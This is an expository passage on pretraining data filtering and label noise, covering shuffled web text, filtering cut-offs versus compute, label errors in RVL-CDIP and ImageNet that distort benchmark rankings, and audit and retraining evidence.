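One reason is that filtering leaves less text, and repeating a small dataset eventually stops helping. Rejected text can also be useful. Mohri and colleagues added web documents with their words randomly shuffled. For a model with 330 million parameters and enough training, this lowered the loss at every amount they tried except the largest, which was eight times the original text. Shuffled documents still show which words tend to occur together. But the experiments were small, and the researchers extrapolated that, for a full-sized pool, the unfiltered web would become the best choice only at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations.

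Other studies disagree on how the best cut-off changes with compute. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) finds that it loosens as compute grows. For training runs of 10²³ operations, it predicts that the best cut-off keeps the top 10% of one web collection and the top 30% of another. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) finds no clear trend in similar tests.

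### The effect on models

An audit counts the bad samples, but the harm also depends on what the model learns from them. Ordinary test scores can hide this harm if the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels. On RVL-CDIP, a classifier that always gave the right category would score only about 90%, because it would disagree with the wrong labels. The best published score is 98.8%, which a model can reach only by reproducing most of the errors. Northcutt and colleagues found something similar among 34 ImageNet models. On photographs whose wrong labels reviewers could correct, the model that ranked first under the original labels ranked 29th under the corrected ones, and the last-placed model rose to first.

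Kreutzer and colleagues compared their audit with the quality of a translation model trained on similar data. Across 21 languages, translation quality had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct sentences, 0.66 with corpus size and 0.73 with the product of the two, which is the number of correct sentences. That number predicted quality better than ε alone, although a correlation across so few languages can have other causes.

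Retraining gives more direct evidence. Larson and Leach trained the same models on the original and the corrected RVL-CDIP labels, then tested them on about 1,000 documents from other sources. Correcting the labels raised every model's average per-category accuracy, by 1.6 to 9.6 points. Larson's group also created this test set, so part of the gain may come from using the same definitions for training and testing.
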